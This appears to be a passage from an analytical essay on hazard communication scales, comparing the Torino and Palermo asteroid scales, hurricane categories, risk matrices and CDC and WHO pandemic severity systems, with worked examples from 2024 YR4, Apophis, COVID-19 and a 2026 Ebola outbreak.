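The background rate is a bigger problem. Chesley and colleagues fitted their formula to estimates from 1994, which ultimately relied on a 1983 study based largely on lunar craters. In November 2002, Peter Brown and colleagues published a rate based on data from US satellites that watch for nuclear explosions. Foust (2002) reported in *Study reduces risks of asteroid impact* that the odds of a devastating collision might be significantly lower than previously thought. The satellites had recorded nearly 300 flashes from small asteroids over eight years, and the new rate for impacts of about 1 Mt was close to one per century, according to SpaceRef's *How often do large asteroids strike Earth*, whereas the Palermo formula gives three.

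Brown's rate is 0.00737 × *E*^−0.9. For 8 Mt it gives one impact every 880 years, which raises the peak value for 2024 YR4 from −0.16 to +0.54. The asteroid's risk goes from slightly below the background to three and a half times the background, with no change in its orbit or size.

Brown's rate has a weakness too, because the flashes came from objects 1 to 10 metres across and applying it to a 55-metre asteroid is an extrapolation. Other estimates lead to the same conclusion, though. D'Abramo uses a yearly rate of 20 × *D*^−2.4, where *D* is the diameter in metres. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a set of slides for IAWN from the month the alert peaked, gives about 5,000 years between impacts of this size.

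| Background rate | Years between impacts like 2024 YR4 | Background chance over 7.8 years | Peak Palermo value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palermo formula | 176 | 4.4% | −0.16 |
| D'Abramo, for 55 metres | 750 | 1.0% | +0.47 |
| Brown's satellite data | 880 | 0.9% | +0.54 |
| Farnocchia | 5,000 | 0.16% | +1.3 |

The threat from 2024 YR4 was about twenty times the background by Farnocchia's figure. He adds that a 1% chance of impact from an asteroid this size should come up about once in 50 years. So the surprising result that a Torino 3 object never exceeded the background seems to come mostly from an old estimate of *f*. ESA has also been inconsistent about the rate, giving "every few thousand years" in one place and every few centuries in another.

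The value for Apophis also goes up with newer data. *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) cites a 2021 calculation that used 3,025 near-Earth objects at least roughly as bright as Apophis, each with a yearly impact chance of 1.66 in a billion. Multiplying these gives one impact every 200,000 years, compared with one every 11,500 years in the Palermo formula. That would raise Apophis's 2004 peak to about +2.3. Both asteroids move up by more than a point, so the scale's zero point shifts, but Apophis still leads by about one.

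There may be good reason to keep the formula unchanged, because a fixed background rate lets specialists compare a value from 2025 directly with one from 2004 and preserves the meaning of the −2 threshold for checks. But they should treat 0 as a reference mark, not as the actual background risk.

### Dividing by time

Each tenfold increase in *T* lowers the value by one, so an asteroid with the same chance of impact scores one point lower if the impact is 80 years away instead of 8. Chesley and colleagues say that the scale naturally reflects urgency, and they test this on Eros, a large asteroid that might hit the Earth in about a million years with a probability of around one in a million. The expected energy is 160 Mt, far more than for Apophis, but the Palermo value is only −3.9. They conclude that the impact may worry "future Earthlings, but not … us".

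More time also allows more observations and a better chance of deflecting the asteroid, so a lower score for a distant date makes sense. But the size of the reduction depends on the background rate, not on how useful the extra years would be. Increasing the time until impact from 2 years to 10 lowers the value by 0.7, and so does increasing it from 20 years to 100. The extra 8 years could give a deflection mission enough time to build a spacecraft, while the extra 80 might hardly matter.

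Extreme cases show the problem more clearly. A 2 Mt asteroid that was certain to hit in 90 years would have a Torino level of 8 but a Palermo value of −0.19, about the same as 2024 YR4 at its peak. A 1 in 64,000 chance of an 8 Mt impact tomorrow would have a Palermo value of 0, the same as a 4.4% chance of the same impact in 7.8 years.

Dividing by *T* is right for judging whether a threat stands out from the background risk, but it is a poor guide to what to do first. An asteroid 20 years away may deserve a space mission more than one three months away, because nobody could deflect the second one in time. Chesley and colleagues did not expect one number to cover everything, and proposed also reporting the expected energy, which ignores the time until impact. The expected energy was about 0.25 Mt for 2024 YR4 at its peak and 40 Mt for Apophis.

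### Why the background rate has to be known

The Palermo value cannot be calculated without *f*, so the method cannot be used for dangers with no record of past events, such as a catastrophe caused by AI. Asteroid specialists have lunar craters, satellite data and telescope surveys, but their estimates for an object like 2024 YR4 still differ by a factor of nearly thirty. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) traces such estimates back to 1941, when one astronomer thought at least 100,000 years probably passed between collisions, and describes population modelling as an active area of research.

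The Palermo value also depends on which objects the background rate includes. Chesley and colleagues count all asteroids and comets, including those already found and shown to be harmless. They rejected a rate for undiscovered objects only, because it falls as surveys find more of them and is therefore a poor fixed reference. The choice makes little difference for objects the size of 2024 YR4, since astronomers have found fewer than 20,000 of roughly half a million, by ESA's estimate. But they have found nearly all of the largest asteroids, so the remaining risk from unknown ones is much lower than the formula implies. A newly found threat of that size would therefore stand out more than its Palermo value suggests.

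D'Abramo proposes using the background rate to discount early warnings. He divides the number of asteroids of a given size that hit the Earth each year by the number that enter the risk lists each year. For an object about 300 metres across, the result is below one in a million, and he argues that this was a better early guide to whether Apophis would hit the Earth than the calculated probability of 1 in 38. But his figure is an average over all listed objects, most of which have tiny chances of impact. It doesn't account for the observations that had set Apophis apart from almost all the others by the time its calculated probability reached 1 in 38.

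## How readers misread hazard numbers

The public can misunderstand a Torino level even when astronomers calculate it correctly and publish it with its official description. Readers of hazard numbers make at least four mistakes. They treat a low level as an alarm, see a changed level as proof that the experts blundered, assume the level covers every harm the event could do, and think the steps between levels are equal. These mistakes need different remedies. Calmer wording may help readers who are alarmed by a low level, but it won't help someone who thinks a low-category hurricane can't flood their house.

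### Level 1 in the headlines

On 24 August 2003, an American survey telescope found the asteroid 2003 QQ47, about 1.2 km across. After six days of observations, astronomers could not rule out an impact on 21 March 2014. The British government's Near Earth Object Information Centre put the odds at 1 in 909,000 and the Torino level at 1, and issued a press release on 2 September. Spiked's *Near Earth, but far out* (2003) lists headlines that followed, such as "Earth is doomed" in the Daily Record and "Asteroid could blast us back to dark ages" in the Mirror. *Asteroid Scares* (Britt, 2003) reports that new observations had ruled out the impact before some of the stories appeared. The press had ignored the three other asteroids that had reached level 1 that year.

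Level 1 was the correct rating, since the centre estimated the impact energy at 350,000 megatons, and at those odds Binzel's formula gives 0.0004, which is inside level 1. The problem was the label, which in the 1999 wording was "events meriting careful monitoring". Astronomers understood this to mean that somebody should keep observing the object, but Binzel told Rayl that the public thought scientists were worried and were watching to find out "if we're going to die". Chapman and Mulligan (2002) had raised this problem a year earlier in *NEO Impact Hazard Scales in the Context of Other Hazard Scales*. They pointed out that monitoring is a job for astronomers and that the scale gave ordinary people no guidance on what to do.

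It is less clear how many readers were misled. Kevin Yates, who managed the British centre, said almost all the coverage had included the tiny odds and the expected drop in the rating. Editors printed frightening headlines even though they had the right numbers, so the headlines are weak evidence of what anyone believed.

The case of 2002 NT7, a year earlier, is better evidence that journalists misunderstood. Its chance of impact was around 1 in 100,000. Morrison (2003) recounts in *2003 QQ47* that Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's near-Earth object office, gave six interviews to BBC reporters, most of whom began by assuming that there would be a collision. Some journalists also used the wrong scale. The asteroid was on the border between Torino levels 0 and 1, but it was the first to have a positive Palermo value, and Mulligan and Chapman, in *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, blame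 news outlets for treating that as the story.

### Corrections that look like blunders

In *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005), Yeomans says that "what the general public sees is that NASA predicts an impact" and then withdraws the prediction the next day. But a correct forecast for an asteroid that is going to miss normally ends with such a withdrawal.

The public's suspicion was sometimes fair. In March 1998 Brian Marsden, director of the Minor Planet Center, announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 might hit the Earth in 2028. He lacked the software to calculate the odds. According to Morrison, specialists at JPL needed only two hours to rule out an impact, using observations Marsden already had. The next day astronomers found older images that also ruled it out, and the press reported that new data had corrected the prediction.

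The calculation for 2000 SG344, two years later, was sound. An international panel confirmed a 1 in 500 chance of impact, NASA announced it on a Friday, and within hours new observations had ruled out the impact. Nobody was at work that weekend to correct the announcement. Newspaper readers could not tell this case from the previous one.

Keeping quiet had risks too. In 1999 the orbit specialist Andrea Milani asked colleagues to check a paper on the asteroid 1999 AN10, whose chance of impact was under one in a million, and then posted it on his website without publicity. Benny Peiser, a social anthropologist who ran an asteroid-hazard newsletter, found the paper and alleged a cover-up. In 2003 Britt asked eight experts whether astronomers should hold back such results until they had more data, and all eight said no.

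### New words for the same numbers

Binzel and his colleagues had drafted new wording for the Torino scale by September 2003. They published it in a book chapter in late 2004 and announced it in April 2005. The calculations did not change. The old labels below come from Infoplease's *A Richter Scale for Close Encounter Asteroids*, and the new ones come from NASA.

| Levels | Label in 1999 | Revised label | Who should pay attention, in the revised text |
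|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Events having no practical consequences | No hazard | Nobody |
| 1 | Events meriting careful monitoring | Normal | Not the public |
| 2 to 4 | Events meriting concern | Meriting attention by astronomers | Astronomers; at 3 and 4 also the public and officials, if under a decade away |
| 5 to 7 | Threatening events | Threatening | Astronomers and, within stated time limits, governments |
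| 8 to 10 | Certain collisions | Certain collisions | Not stated |

The earlier wording, "concern", described a feeling without specifying who should have it. The revised text names a group at most levels, as Chapman and Mulligan had urged. For levels 1 to 4, it also states that new observations will probably return the object to level 0, so readers of the description should expect the downgrade and not take it for a mistake.

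The first big test came before the announcement. On 20 December 2004, the Italian and American computing centres found a possible impact in 2029 by the asteroid now called Apophis, then known as 2004 MN4. The measurements from its discovery in June fitted the newer ones badly, so they waited. On 23 December, after an astronomer had remeasured the June images, they published a rating of 2, the highest so far. A day later the chance had risen to about 1 in 60 and the rating to 4. It peaked at about 1 in 38 on 27 December. That same day, astronomers found the asteroid in images from March, and the longer track ruled out an impact in 2029. (The March measurements were themselves faulty. Radar later halved the predicted miss distance, but it also excluded the impact.)

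That week, the public could read three different descriptions of the danger. NASA's notice, *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4 Reaches Highest Score To Date On Hazard Scale* (Yeomans, Chesley and Chodas, 2004), used the new text for level 2, which tells the public not to be concerned. A Space.com story quoted in *NEO News (01/27/05) MN4 & Deep Impact* (Morrison, 2005) explained level 4 with the old phrase "meriting concern". Another, *Asteroid Watch* (2004), explained level 4 as "careful monitoring", the old label for level 1.

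Few people noticed the alert, because it came over Christmas and the Indian Ocean tsunami took over the news on 26 December. An asteroid with a 1 in 38 chance of hitting the Earth therefore got less attention than one with a 1 in 909,000 chance. Binzel cited the episode in favour of the revised scale, because the level 4 text had correctly described a return to a low level as the most likely outcome. The episode shows that the text was accurate, but since so few people noticed the alert, it hardly shows that the text calmed anyone.

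*Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, from MIT News, reports that the revision drew on nearly a year of consultation with astronomers but mentions no trial of the labels on lay readers. It also wrongly describes Apophis's drop to level 1 as "effectively removing any chance of collision", which is the meaning of level 0.

Binzel told Science News Explores' *Killers from Outer Space* that an object below level 5 shouldn't really reach the newspapers. That doesn't quite match the text of his scale, which calls for public attention to some objects at levels 3 and 4. 2024 YR4 was one of those objects.

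### Peiser and Marsden's objections

After the 2003 scare, Peiser and Marsden wanted astronomers to drop the Torino scale. Peiser objected that both it and the Palermo scale flag objects before anyone knows their orbits well enough. He said in Britt (2005), *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised*, that the central issue in communicating a risk is "the reliability of observational data" and the historical context, more than the probability or size of an impact.

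Marsden proposed measuring that reliability with what he called the Purgatorio Ratio. This is the length of time astronomers have tracked an object divided by the time left until its first possible impact. He considered an event "of no conceivable interest" if the ratio was under 0.01. The ratio is easy to calculate for three well-known alerts, counting tracking time from each object's first observation.

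| Object | Tracked for | Time until impact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 QQ47, at the alert | 6 days | 10.6 years | 0.0016 |
| Apophis, 24 December 2004 | 188 days | 24.3 years | 0.021 |
| 2024 YR4, 27 January 2025 | 33 days | 7.9 years | 0.011 |

Marsden's rule would have prevented the 2003 scare, and 2024 YR4 would have passed the cut-off at about the time it reached level 3. But Marsden also told Adler that his ratio would avoid the "silly business" over Apophis. It would have avoided the daily jumps, since the ratio changes slowly, but Apophis was well above the cut-off. He could have dismissed it only by ignoring the June observations.

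The ratio also doesn't measure an asteroid's size or its probability of impact. An asteroid that astronomers have followed for years can have a high ratio and a negligible chance of hitting anything. The ratio would work better as a note on how firm a Torino level is than as a replacement for it.

A 2014 IAWN workshop on communication went further than either critic. It found probabilistic scales "of limited value" for non-experts and recommended a new scale without probabilities. Ten years later, astronomers were still using the Torino scale for 2024 YR4.

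### Hurricane categories and water

People can also understand a level correctly but apply it to a harm it doesn't measure. The Saffir-Simpson scale rates hurricanes from 1 to 5 by their maximum sustained wind speed. Category 1 starts at 119 km/h and category 5 at 252 km/h. But *Fatalities in the United States from Atlantic Tropical Cyclones* (Rappaport, 2014) attributed about nine in ten direct deaths between 1963 and 2012 to water. Storm surge, the seawater that a storm's winds push ashore, caused roughly half of all these deaths, and flooding from rain caused about a quarter.

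Wind speed, which determines a hurricane's category, is a poor guide to its storm surge or rainfall. Surge also depends on the storm's size and the shape of the coast, and rainfall depends heavily on how slowly the storm moves. Hurricane Charley hit Florida in 2004 at category 4 with a surge of about 2 metres. Hurricane Ike hit Texas in 2008 at category 2, but its surge was more than twice as high. Hurricane Florence had weakened to category 1 by the time it reached North Carolina in 2018, but it dropped more than 75 cm of rain in places.

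*The Dynamics of Hurricane Risk Perception* (Meyer, Baker and colleagues, 2014) reports surveys of coastal residents taken as hurricanes Isaac and Sandy approached in 2012. Residents overestimated the chance of hurricane-force winds at their homes and thought wind was a greater threat than water. Many had prepared for a short windstorm rather than a flood. The study doesn't show that the hurricane category, which is based on wind speed, caused this mistake. People may think of hurricanes as wind anyway, but the category would do nothing to correct them.

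In 2010 the US National Hurricane Center removed the typical surge height for each category from the Saffir-Simpson hurricane scale, because real surges so often failed to match it, and added "wind" to the scale's name. This made the scale more accurate but removed its only mention of water. Since 2017 forecasters have issued separate storm surge watches and warnings for specific stretches of coast. That seems better than adjusting the categories, because a family deciding whether to leave needs to know how deep the water could get where they live.

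### Experiments on words and levels

Unlike press scares, experiments can separate the effect of a label from the effect of a headline. The best-known experiments use the vocabulary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 people what probabilities they thought such phrases conveyed in sentences from IPCC reports. Their answers were much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult the definitions. Budescu and other colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 in 25 samples from 24 countries. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase in the sentence.

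If people read asteroid warnings in the same way, the revised Torino text could mislead them at levels 1 and 2, where it calls a collision "extremely unlikely" and "very unlikely" without giving numbers. Levels 3 and 4 include a figure. A reader who takes "extremely unlikely" to mean 5% would have overestimated the risk from 2003 QQ47 by a factor of about 45,000.

The severity of an asteroid impact probably makes this misreading worse. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, found that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when it described a more severe outcome.

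People also expect the steps between numbered levels to be equal. When Apophis went from level 2 to level 4 on the Torino scale, its level doubled while its chance of impact rose fivefold, by NASA's figures. Both Apophis and, two decades later, 2024 YR4 skipped a level when their chance of impact crossed 1%, a threshold that *Revising the Torino Scale*, in The Space Review, calls "essentially arbitrary".

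Binzel hoped people would learn the Torino levels as they had learned earthquake magnitudes. But Mulligan and Chapman note that Californians know what a magnitude means because they have felt earthquakes, and almost nobody has felt an asteroid impact.

Even regular use of a scale may not teach people how its steps are spaced. Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues (2023), in *A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale*, analysed 3,195 survey responses from people who ski or travel in North American avalanche country. Avalanche danger rises roughly exponentially over the scale's five levels, but the most common view among respondents was that it rises in equal steps. Those with less training and fewer days in the mountains relied on the ratings most.

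## One axis or two: risk matrices and pandemic severity

A scale that ranks two dangers in the wrong order will mislead even a reader who understands every level. This can happen whenever someone sorts combinations of probability and severity into a few ranked boxes. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one axis and severity on the other, in which each cell is green, yellow or red. People use risk matrices for building projects, terrorism and climate change. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reports that they are especially popular when there is little data. The Torino chart is similar, although some of its borders slope.

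### Cox's conditions

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) asked how well a matrix's colours agree with risk in the usual sense of probability times severity. He measured both from 0 to 1, so a 50% chance of a harm with severity 0.4 is a risk of 0.2.

On such a grid, points of equal risk lie on a curve that falls from left to right, because a danger twice as severe and half as likely has the same risk. The borders between cells are vertical and horizontal, so the curves cut through cells and no colouring can follow them exactly. Cox therefore settled for three weaker conditions. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the project-management blog Eight to Late, explains them.

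- *Weak consistency*: every point in a red cell has a higher risk than every point in a green cell.
- *Betweenness*: a rise in both chance and severity cannot lead from green to red without passing through another colour.
- *Consistent colouring*: a cell that shares risk values with red cells but not with green ones must be red, and the reverse for green. Yellow is for cells that share values with both or lie between them.

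These requirements settle most of the design. Under weak consistency, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one, because the curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would leave part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. Red also can't appear in the left column or the bottom row, where severity or chance falls towards zero and every cell contains some points with almost no risk. A matrix with red and green therefore needs at least three colours.

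If a matrix meets all three conditions, every cell in the left column and bottom row must be green, and the next column and the next row up can't contain red. A three-by-three matrix can then be coloured in only one way.

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High chance | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium chance | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low chance | Green | Green | Green |

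A four-by-four matrix in three colours also has only one, with seven green cells, five yellow and four red.

Even the permitted matrix can rank a larger risk below a smaller one. If its cells are equal in size, a 30% chance of the worst possible harm (a risk of 0.3) is green, while a 40% chance of a harm of 0.4 (a risk of only 0.16) is yellow. The matrix is also close to useless for rare catastrophes, since they all fall in the bottom row. Logarithmic axes like those of the Torino chart spread out the small probabilities, but lines of equal risk still run diagonally across the cells.

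Many risk matrices don't meet even these conditions. A review summarised in JPT, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine, found that most of the papers it examined had inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

### Worse than a coin toss

Cox's most striking example is a two-by-two matrix that divides both chance and severity at 0.5. A danger is "low" if both are under 0.5, "high" if both are over, and "medium" otherwise. Suppose the chance and severity of each danger add up to 0.75, so that worse dangers are less likely.

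| Chance | Severity | Rating | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

In this group, every danger rated low has a risk above 0.125 and every danger rated medium has a risk below it. Whenever the matrix rates two of these dangers differently, it puts them in the wrong order. A coin toss would get the order right half the time, which is why Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless".

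The example is contrived, because real dangers don't lie exactly on a line, and with some scatter the matrix would rank some pairs correctly. But negative correlation is common, as Eight to Late points out. Small earthquakes, epidemics and asteroid impacts happen far more often than large ones.

### A rank reversal on the Torino chart

The Torino scale can also rank two objects in the wrong order, such as an asteroid with a 1.1% chance of a 3-megaton impact and another with a 0.9% chance of a 1,000-megaton impact. At the speed and density used earlier for 2024 YR4, they would be about 40 and 280 metres across.

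The smaller one is above the 1% line and rates level 3. The larger one is below the line, where Binzel's formula, *E* × *p*^1.5, gives 0.85, or level 2.

| | Smaller asteroid | Larger asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 3 Mt | 1,000 Mt |
| Chance of impact | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Torino level | 3 | 2 |
| Expected energy | 0.033 Mt | 9 Mt |
| Palermo value, if the impact is 10 years away | −1.1 | +0.9 |

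The asteroid with the lower Torino level has about 270 times the expected energy of the other. The Palermo scale, which has no cells, ranks it higher.

The reversal comes from the straight border at 1%, which overrides Binzel's formula. Even though the formula gives probability more weight than energy, the larger asteroid still scores about 250 times higher than the smaller one under it.

The Torino chart also fails Cox's test of betweenness. An impact that is certain to happen is white (level 0) at 0.9 Mt and red (level 8) at 1.1 Mt, with no other zone in between.

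Defenders of the Torino scale can reply that a communication tool need not rank dangers by expected loss. Multiplying probability by severity is only a convention, which Eight to Late says people usually adopt without justification. A newspaper reader mostly wants to know whether the asteroid is likely to hit and whether to do anything about it, and rarely has to choose between two asteroids. Astronomers who do have to choose can use the Palermo scale.

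This is a good defence of simple levels, but a weaker defence of this particular reversal, because the advice changes with the level. If both possible impacts were less than a decade away, the public and officials would be advised to pay attention to the smaller asteroid, but only astronomers would be advised to pay attention to the larger one. It is hard to see how that helps readers, since the larger asteroid could devastate a region and is nearly as likely to hit. Such cases should be rare, though, because few asteroids of any size come near a 1% chance of impact.

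### Pandemic severity by deaths alone

Public health officials in the United States faced a similar choice and replaced a single scale with a chart. In February 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the Pandemic Severity Index, with five categories modelled on those for hurricanes. The category depended on the case fatality ratio, the share of sick people who die.

| Category | Case fatality ratio | US deaths if 30% of people fall ill | Advice on closing schools |
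|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Under 90,000 | Generally not recommended |
| 2 | 0.1% to 0.5% | 90,000 to 450,000 | Consider, for up to 4 weeks |
| 3 | 0.5% to 1% | 450,000 to 900,000 | Consider, for up to 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1% to 2% | 900,000 to 1.8 million | Recommended, for up to 12 weeks |
| 5 | 2% or more | 1.8 million or more | Recommended, for up to 12 weeks |

The index was easy to act on because each category came with advice. But the CDC assumed that 30% of the population would fall ill in any pandemic, so two viruses that killed the same share of patients would be in the same category even if one spread faster.

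The 2009 influenza pandemic exposed another problem, which is that early case counts can overstate severity. In the first weeks, the cases reported to the CDC gave a fatality ratio of 0.3%, which is category 2. *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2013) puts the true figure at about a tenth of that, which is category 1. Most people with mild flu never see a doctor or get a test, so the early counts consisted largely of the sickest patients.

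The error can also go the other way, since patients may die weeks after they fall ill. A single national ratio hides differences between age groups and doesn't measure how many people will miss work or need a hospital bed. The CDC's *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017) says that the agency replaced the index after its experience in 2009.

### Two axes

The replacement, the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework, is a chart with transmissibility (how easily the disease spreads) on one axis and clinical severity (how sick it makes the people who catch it) on the other. Reed and colleagues, all at the CDC, designed it for use in two stages.

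In the early weeks, when data are poor, officials rate each axis only as low to moderate or as moderate to high. This gives four quadrants.

| | Lower clinical severity | Higher clinical severity |
|---|---|---|
| Higher transmissibility | B: reduce spread, prepare for absences from schools and workplaces | D: treat early and reduce spread |
| Lower transmissibility | A: similar to seasonal flu | C: treat early and reduce spread |

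Reed and colleagues set the border for the fatality ratio at this stage at 1%, ten times the midpoint they use later, to allow for the mild cases that early counts miss. The misleading 0.3% from 2009 would have fallen below that border, which was the correct side. But they had the 2009 data when they chose the factor of ten, so this result doesn't show that the factor will suit the next pandemic.

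Once better data arrive, officials score transmissibility from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 7. These are three of the nine measures.

| Score | Share of the community that falls ill | People infected by each case at the start (R₀) | Case fatality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 10% | Up to 1.1 | Under 0.02% |
| 2 | 11% to 15% | 1.2 to 1.3 | 0.02% to 0.05% |
| 3 | 16% to 20% | 1.4 to 1.5 | 0.05% to 0.1% |
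| 4 | 21% to 24% | 1.6 to 1.7 | 0.1% to 0.25% |
| 5 | 25% or more | 1.8 or more | 0.25% to 0.5% |
| 6 | | | 0.5% to 1% |
| 7 | | | Over 1% |

The score for each axis is the median of the available measures. A median suits an ordinal scale because it depends only on the order of the levels, not the distance between them.

The benefit of two axes is clearest when two pandemics would kill the same number of people. Suppose one virus makes 30% of Americans ill and kills 0.04% of those patients, while another makes 8% ill and kills 0.15%. Both would cause about 37,000 deaths in the 2010 population. The first scores 5 for transmissibility and 2 for severity. It would make some 93 million people ill, so employers would struggle more with it. The second scores 1 for transmissibility and 4 for severity. It would make 25 million ill, but doctors would worry more about each case because the risk of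 death would be almost four times as high.

Reed and colleagues also coloured the chart by expected deaths, so anyone who wants a single measure can still have one.

### 2009, 1918 and COVID-19 on the chart

For the 2009 pandemic, Reed and colleagues used four measures of transmissibility. About 20% of Americans fell ill, 13% of the people who lived with a patient caught the disease, R₀ was 1.4, and flu-like illness accounted for 7% of visits to the doctor at the peak. Each of these scores 3. On severity, the fatality ratio was 0.02% and there were 4.7 deaths for every 100 patients in hospital, which both score 2. (They list the share of patients admitted to hospital as 0.05% and also give it a 2. By their own scale 0.05% would be a 1, and the other two figures imply a share of about 0.4%, so this is presumably a misprint for 0.5%.)

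The scores vary a lot by age. Among people under 18, 26% fell ill but only 0.005% of patients died, which gives 5 for transmissibility and 1 for severity. Those over 65 scored 2 and 4. The national score would have misled both a school board and a nursing home manager.

The 1918 pandemic is in the top right corner. About 28% of Americans fell ill, according to household surveys of the time, and about 675,000 died out of a population of 103 million. Roughly 2.3% of those who fell ill died, so the pandemic gets the maximum score on both measures, 5 for the share who fell ill and 7 for the fatality ratio.

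COVID-19 is harder to place, partly because the scale was built from influenza data. In May 2020 the CDC's best estimates for planning were an R₀ of 2.5, a fatality ratio of 0.4% among patients with symptoms, and a hospital admission rate of 3.4%. That R₀ scores 5 for transmissibility, the maximum. The fatality ratio and the admission rate both score 5 for severity, and the ratio of deaths to admissions, about 12%, scores 4, so the median severity score is 5. In July the CDC changed its fatality estimate to 0.65% of all infected people and estimated that 40% of infections caused no symptoms. That works out at 1.1% of patients with symptoms, which would score 7.

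| Pandemic | Case fatality ratio | 2007 category | Transmissibility (of 5) | Clinical severity (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | 2.3% | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2009 influenza | 0.02% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| COVID-19, May 2020 estimates | 0.4% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| COVID-19, July 2020 estimates | 1.1% | 4 | 5 | 7, from the fatality ratio alone |

On the old index, COVID-19 would have moved from category 2 to category 4 in two months, even though the virus had not changed. On the chart, its severity score is also uncertain, but the May figures already put its transmissibility score at the maximum. The 30% assumption would also have been a poor guide. By February 2022, antibody tests suggested that 58% of Americans had been infected, although not all of them had fallen ill.

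The chart is harder to put in a headline than a category, and a pair of scores doesn't specify which measures to take. When Reed and colleagues published the chart, the CDC was still working out which measures should go with each combination of scores.

### WHO's phases and the dispute of 2009

In 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) used a different single scale that measured only spread. Phase 4 meant that a new influenza virus was causing sustained community outbreaks in at least one country. Phase 5 meant that it was causing them in at least two countries of one WHO region, and phase 6, the highest, meant that it had also caused them in a second region.

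WHO declared phase 4 on 27 April 2009, phase 5 two days later and phase 6 on 11 June. The ratings were correct, since the virus was spreading on several continents. Margaret Chan, WHO's Director-General, said on 11 June that she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity. But phase 6 was the top of the scale, and many people took it to mean that the disease was as bad as a pandemic could be.

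Several European governments had signed contracts that committed them to buy vaccine once WHO declared a pandemic, and some ended up with far more doses than they used. In 2010 critics questioned whether advisers with ties to drug companies had influenced WHO, both in a report to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly and in an investigation in the medical journal *BMJ*. Critics also noticed that a WHO web page had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" until WHO removed the phrase in May 2009. WHO answered that its formal definitions of the phases had never included severity.

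In 2011, an independent committee under Harvey Fineberg, an American physician, found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it called the phases needlessly complex and criticised WHO for having no good measure of severity. This criticism seems right. A reader needs to know how bad a pandemic is as well as how far it has spread, and people will guess the severity if a scale doesn't include it.

In 2013 WHO cut its pandemic phases to four, named interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition, and told countries to base their actions on their own assessments of risk. A separate system, the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment, now rates an influenza epidemic on transmissibility, seriousness of disease and impact on health care, without combining the three ratings into one.

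*Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework* (Pung and Lee, 2019) describes how Singapore's health ministry tried this system with weekly data from hospitals, clinics and the national laboratory. For transmissibility and seriousness, the ministry compared each week with the previous two years and set alert thresholds at the 70th and 90th percentiles. These ratings therefore measure how unusual a week is for Singapore, much as the Palermo scale compares an asteroid with the background rate. The same level can correspond to different numbers of patients in another country, or in Singapore after two bad years.

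### A two-step international alarm

WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" for any disease, separately from the influenza phases. The International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind nearly all countries, grant this power and define such an emergency as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

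For years, WHO either declared an international emergency or did not, with no levels in between. Polio has been an emergency since 2014, with few cases a year, and COVID-19 received the same rating on 30 January 2020. That was the highest alarm in international law at the time, according to WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026). Many people remember the alarm as starting on 11 March 2020, when WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic, but that word had no legal force.

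Countries added a second step in World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), a resolution that took effect on 19 September 2025. After declaring an international emergency, the Director-General must now decide whether it is also a "pandemic emergency". The event has to be caused by a communicable disease and meet all of these conditions:

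- it is spreading widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The higher level therefore requires both spread and damage, unlike the old phase 6. It covers a high risk of harm as well as actual harm, so the Director-General can declare it before hospitals are full.

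Declaring a pandemic emergency changes less than the name suggests. In either kind of emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations and WHO must help countries obtain medical products. The Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would give the higher level more effect. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests. But countries have to ratify the treaty before it takes effect (South Centre, 2025). The amendments to the regulations don't bind the United States and a few other countries that rejected them.

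WHO applied both steps on 17 May 2026, to an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Bundibugyo virus, which caused the outbreak, has no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) declared an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. It listed ten confirmed cases, two of them in Uganda's capital, along with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in one Congolese province.

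The statement explains at length why the outbreak was an international emergency, but not which of the further conditions the outbreak failed to meet. The advice was very specific. Infected people and their contacts were not to travel abroad except for medical evacuation, the two countries were to screen departing travellers, and no other country was to close its borders. WHO's staff wrote these steps for this outbreak, so a reader could not have worked them out from the rating.

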